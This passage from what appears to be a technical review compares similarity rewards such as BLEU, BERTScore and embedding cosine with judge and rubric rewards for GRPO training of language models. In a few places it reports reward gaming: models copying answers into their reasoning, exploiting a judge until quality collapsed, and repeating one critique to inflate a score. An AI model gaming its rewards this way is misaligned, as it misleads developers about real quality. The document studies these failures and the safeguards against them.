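Ratings fell by far the most on ELI5, by 1.27 points with BERTScore training and 1.43 with likelihood training. Li and colleagues partly blame the likelihood result on ELI5's references, which are casual and may be inaccurate. BERTScore rewarded closeness to those same references, so training on it probably gave the model some of the same faults. PrefBERT also used the references, but because it was trained on quality ratings, it can reward a good answer that doesn't resemble a Reddit comment.

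The 3B model fits this account less well. Likelihood training lowered its average GPT-4 rating by one point, while BERTScore training lowered it by only 0.10. Noise, which GRPO's division also enlarges, may have contributed. If so, the signal was unreliable, and a reward with a wider range would not have fixed that.

### Better references

A second experiment supports the view that references matter most. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models with BLEU as the reward and, in one test, with BERTScore.

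The first test compared the scores with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. With one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU scored the preferred answer higher in over 72% of cases. With references by five models, this rose to 74.2%, close to the 76.7% for an eight-billion-parameter reward model. BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. Always choosing the longer answer matched people's preferences 65.1% of the time. With references by a very small Qwen model, BLEU matched them only 60.9% of the time.

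These figures may flatter the scores as rewards, because the site compares answers from different chatbots, while GRPO compares answers from a single model.

Chang and colleagues started from models that their developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. They used BLEU to score each model's answers to 50,000 prompts, then trained the model on the prompts with the lowest scores. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks of difficult requests. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts.

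| Reward | Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 34.3 |
| Reward model | – | 44.1 |
| BLEU | Original dataset | 45.3 |
| BLEU | Five sources together | 44.2 |
| BERTScore | Five sources together | 44.2 |
| BLEU | o4-mini | 42.9 |
| BLEU | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| BLEU | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 |
| BLEU | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| BLEU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

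Training with BERTScore as the reward raised the average by almost ten points, matching both BLEU and the reward model. With the same references, counting matching words and comparing embeddings led to the same average, but changing the references changed it by more than ten points.

Gemini was a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, but its references were much less useful. One likely reason is that Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, while the model being trained could write at most 512. Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU agrees less with human preferences when the reference and the answers differ greatly in length. A good reference for training therefore has to be one the model could plausibly write.

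The choice of prompts also mattered. With BLEU and the original references, training on 1,000 random prompts gave an average of 40.7, while training on the 1,000 easiest gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. When the model's answers already resemble the references, making them more similar helps little.

To check whether any reward would have helped, Chang and colleagues also trained with random numbers as the reward. On 5,000 prompts, the 7B model averaged 35.3 with random rewards and 44.6 with BLEU, and random rewards made a 3B model worse. BLEU therefore provided useful information, which is further evidence that a reference-based reward is strong enough for GRPO.

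However, ordinary likelihood training on the same references did just as well. One pass through the 5,000 prompts gave an average of 40.0, and training for as many updates as GRPO raised it to 45.8. With the 3B model, likelihood training scored 37.7 and the BLEU reward scored 33.8. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two were almost equal. GRPO also has to generate eight answers per prompt, so it used more compute without a clear gain on these benchmarks.

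Likelihood training on the references and BERTScore training both lowered the quality of Li and colleagues' models, and both raised the quality of Chang and colleagues' models. A researcher could therefore run a short round of likelihood training first to check whether the references are good enough for a similarity reward. But the two experiments also differ in their starting models, prompts and group sizes, so the references may not fully explain the different results.

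### Preferences and facts after BLEU training

Two of the paper's authors, who had not helped set up the task, compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models trained on BLEU and on the reward model. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer as good or better in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%, so the second annotator preferred the answer from the model trained on the reward model in 47.5% of cases. The results support the claim that the two models were about equally good, but not that BLEU training was better.

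Chang and colleagues also checked the facts in the answers using VeriScore, an automatic method that extracts each checkable claim and looks for support in web search results. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims for three sets of questions.

| Training | FreshQA | LongFact | AskHistorians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 57.2 | 82.6 | 48.4 |
| Reward model | 56.0 | 81.6 | 45.0 |
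| BLEU | 63.9 | 84.9 | 49.4 |

BLEU training gave the highest share on all three. This is encouraging, since one might expect rewarding word overlap to produce plausible but false details. But about half the claims on AskHistorians still lacked support, and without figures for the untrained model, we can't tell whether BLEU training made it more factual. There are also no figures for BERTScore training.

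Exact details can stay wrong, as one printed example shows. When asked for the age of the world's oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, but each gave a different date of birth in 1903. VeriScore found no support for any of them.

### Learning Tibetan without forgetting Chinese

One reason to choose a similarity reward over likelihood training is to preserve a model's existing abilities. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' Tibetan experiments, the average score on a Chinese reading test after training on translation was 46.97 with the cosine reward and 41.82 with likelihood training.

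That difference may not come from the reward, because likelihood training used a learning rate 40 times as high, which alone could have changed the model more. Zhang and colleagues did not test likelihood training with smaller updates, and they give no reading scores for the version trained on BLEU.

They also trained the model to write Tibetan headlines. The likelihood-trained model had a higher ROUGE-L than the cosine-trained model, 0.31 compared with 0.25, but GPT-5.2 preferred the cosine-trained model's headlines by 51.2% to 35.1%. An article can have many good headlines, so similarity to one reference is a poorer measure of quality for headlines than for translations. On this task, the two models had almost the same reading scores. No human rated the translations or the headlines.

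The cosine reward had a lower limit. If $s$ is the cosine between the output and the reference, the similarity part of the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau,\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau, \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is roughly the similarity that the model had reached after a short round of likelihood training. The limit keeps GRPO from learning from differences between bad outputs. It also creates the one situation in which the signal does vanish, since a group of outputs that all fall below $\tau$ and all use the right script get the same reward.

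The full reward was $1.5R$, plus 1 if the output was in a single language. A mixed-language output very close to the reference can therefore receive nearly 1.5, while an output entirely in the right language but below the limit receives only 1. Zhang and colleagues call the language check a hard constraint, but giving every mixed-language output a total reward of zero would have enforced it more strictly.

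In translation, adding BLEU to this reward lowered the average cosine from 0.72 to 0.62. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that word overlap limits the model. But they measured the result with the same embedding model that supplied the reward, which favors the version trained on that reward alone. A further reward for length did not improve the translations and lowered the reading score by about two points.

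### BERTScore as one reward among four

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a 7B model to watch a film clip and speak the next line of a character. The model first describes the scene, then reasons about it, and finally writes the line. Wang and colleagues gave it four rewards:

- a format reward for writing the three parts in the right order;
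- BERTScore between the spoken line and the reference line;
- the CLIP similarity between the description and the video frames;
- a gain reward, which measures how much the description and reasoning raise the probability of the reference line in a frozen model.

The format reward runs from −5 to 5, so in a simple sum it would overwhelm differences of a few hundredths in BERTScore. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the group's mean from each reward and divided by the group's standard deviation before taking a weighted sum. Each reward then contributes in proportion to its weight.

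They added safeguards against two ways of gaming the rewards. If the model's output is missing a part, any reward that needs that part is zero. The model could also raise the gain reward by writing the answer inside its reasoning, so the program removes reasoning sentences that copy the model's own answer and subtracts a penalty for them.

GPT-5-mini scored each version's lines from 0 to 100 for their use of the video, fit to the character and naturalness. The average was 69.8 before reward training and 73.1 after. Removing the CLIP reward lowered the average to 72.4, and removing the gain reward lowered it to 69.9. No version left out BERTScore, so its contribution is unknown.

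Raising BERTScore's weight from 1 to 1.2, with the other three weights left at 1, lowered the score for use of the video from 74.1 to 71.4 and the score for fit to the character from 70.5 to 67.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that too much emphasis on similarity makes the model match the surface of the reference. That may be right, but it is surprising that a 20% change in one weight did more harm than removing the CLIP reward. The main results come from one training run, and without repeated runs the drop could partly be chance.

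Five people who knew the films rated 300 examples. They preferred the reward-trained model to the version before reward training by 56% to 22% for use of the video, 64% to 15% for fit to the character and 40% to 28% for naturalness. All three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest was in naturalness, which Wang and colleagues say depends mainly on the BERTScore reward. The strongest text-only role-playing model did as well as the reward-trained model on naturalness.

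### Judges and rubrics

Many newer systems still use references but have a language model read them. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes two such rewards. In one, a judge model compares the answer with the reference and scores it from 1 to 10. In the other, a language model turns the reference into a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should do, and the judge scores the answer against that list. A rubric can require the right date while leaving the wording open, which a single similarity score can't do.

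Zhao and colleagues' experiment on reconstructing texts is one of the few that compare BERTScore with a judge, and only the judge's rewards led to an improvement. More often, researchers leave similarity out of the comparison. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares its method with judges that give one overall score, judges that score each rubric item separately, and tournaments between answers. These experiments can show which kind of judge works best, but not how much any of them improves on BERTScore.

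Judges can also have trouble separating answers of similar quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that scoring each answer separately squeezed a group's scores into about a quarter of the available range. GRPO's division would undo that squeezing if the answers kept their order. But if a judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, a quarter of the range leaves only two or three different scores, so many answers tie. BERTScore rarely produces ties, though its small differences may mean nothing. Beam's developers got better results by having the judge compare answers in pairs and pick the better one.

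Models learn to exploit judges as well. In an early version of Beam's training, quality peaked and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward. The developers also penalized length because the judge was biased toward long answers. *RankBuffer* (2026) notes that language models' judgments still depend on the order and wordiness of the answers. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), ordinary training with rubrics raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6 and put stray symbols into stories. A version that compared answers in pairs and changed the rubrics over time lowered the measure to 7.5.

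A language model that judges similarity can also reward repetition, as BERTScore can. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques similar to people's, with a language model judging the similarity. When the reward was recall, the trained model wrote far too many critiques, since each one might match something a person had written. When the reward was an $F$ score, which also counts precision, it eventually repeated the same critique over and over. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first, which isn't possible with BERTScore because its fixed formula doesn't take instructions.

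### Where similarity rewards are still useful

The main advantage of a similarity reward is that it takes little compute. Chang and colleagues computed BLEU in about 0.8 milliseconds per answer with the faster of two programs, compared with 39 milliseconds for the 8B reward model. BERTScore is slower than BLEU because it runs a neural network, but that network is far smaller than most judges. The gap can be much larger with rubrics, since the medical study with rubric rewards calls its judge once per item for each answer, or 80 times for a prompt with eight answers and ten items. References can also be cheap. Chang and colleagues paid about $352 for four language models to answer 50,000 prompts.

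Similarity rewards also suit languages and subjects for which no reliable judge exists. Zhang and colleagues needed only pairs of Tibetan and Chinese sentences to adapt their embedding model. In role-play and X-ray reports, researchers use BERTScore to keep the text close to a known good example, and other rewards to check the picture or the medical findings.

The case for these rewards is weaker for the most capable models. Li, Chang, Wang, Zhang and their colleagues all trained models with at most eight billion parameters, and stronger models or people could write better reference answers than these models' own. Developers of a leading model have no stronger model to copy, and paying experts to write long answers that beat its own is expensive. A judge may still recognize the better of two answers when nobody has written a better reference.
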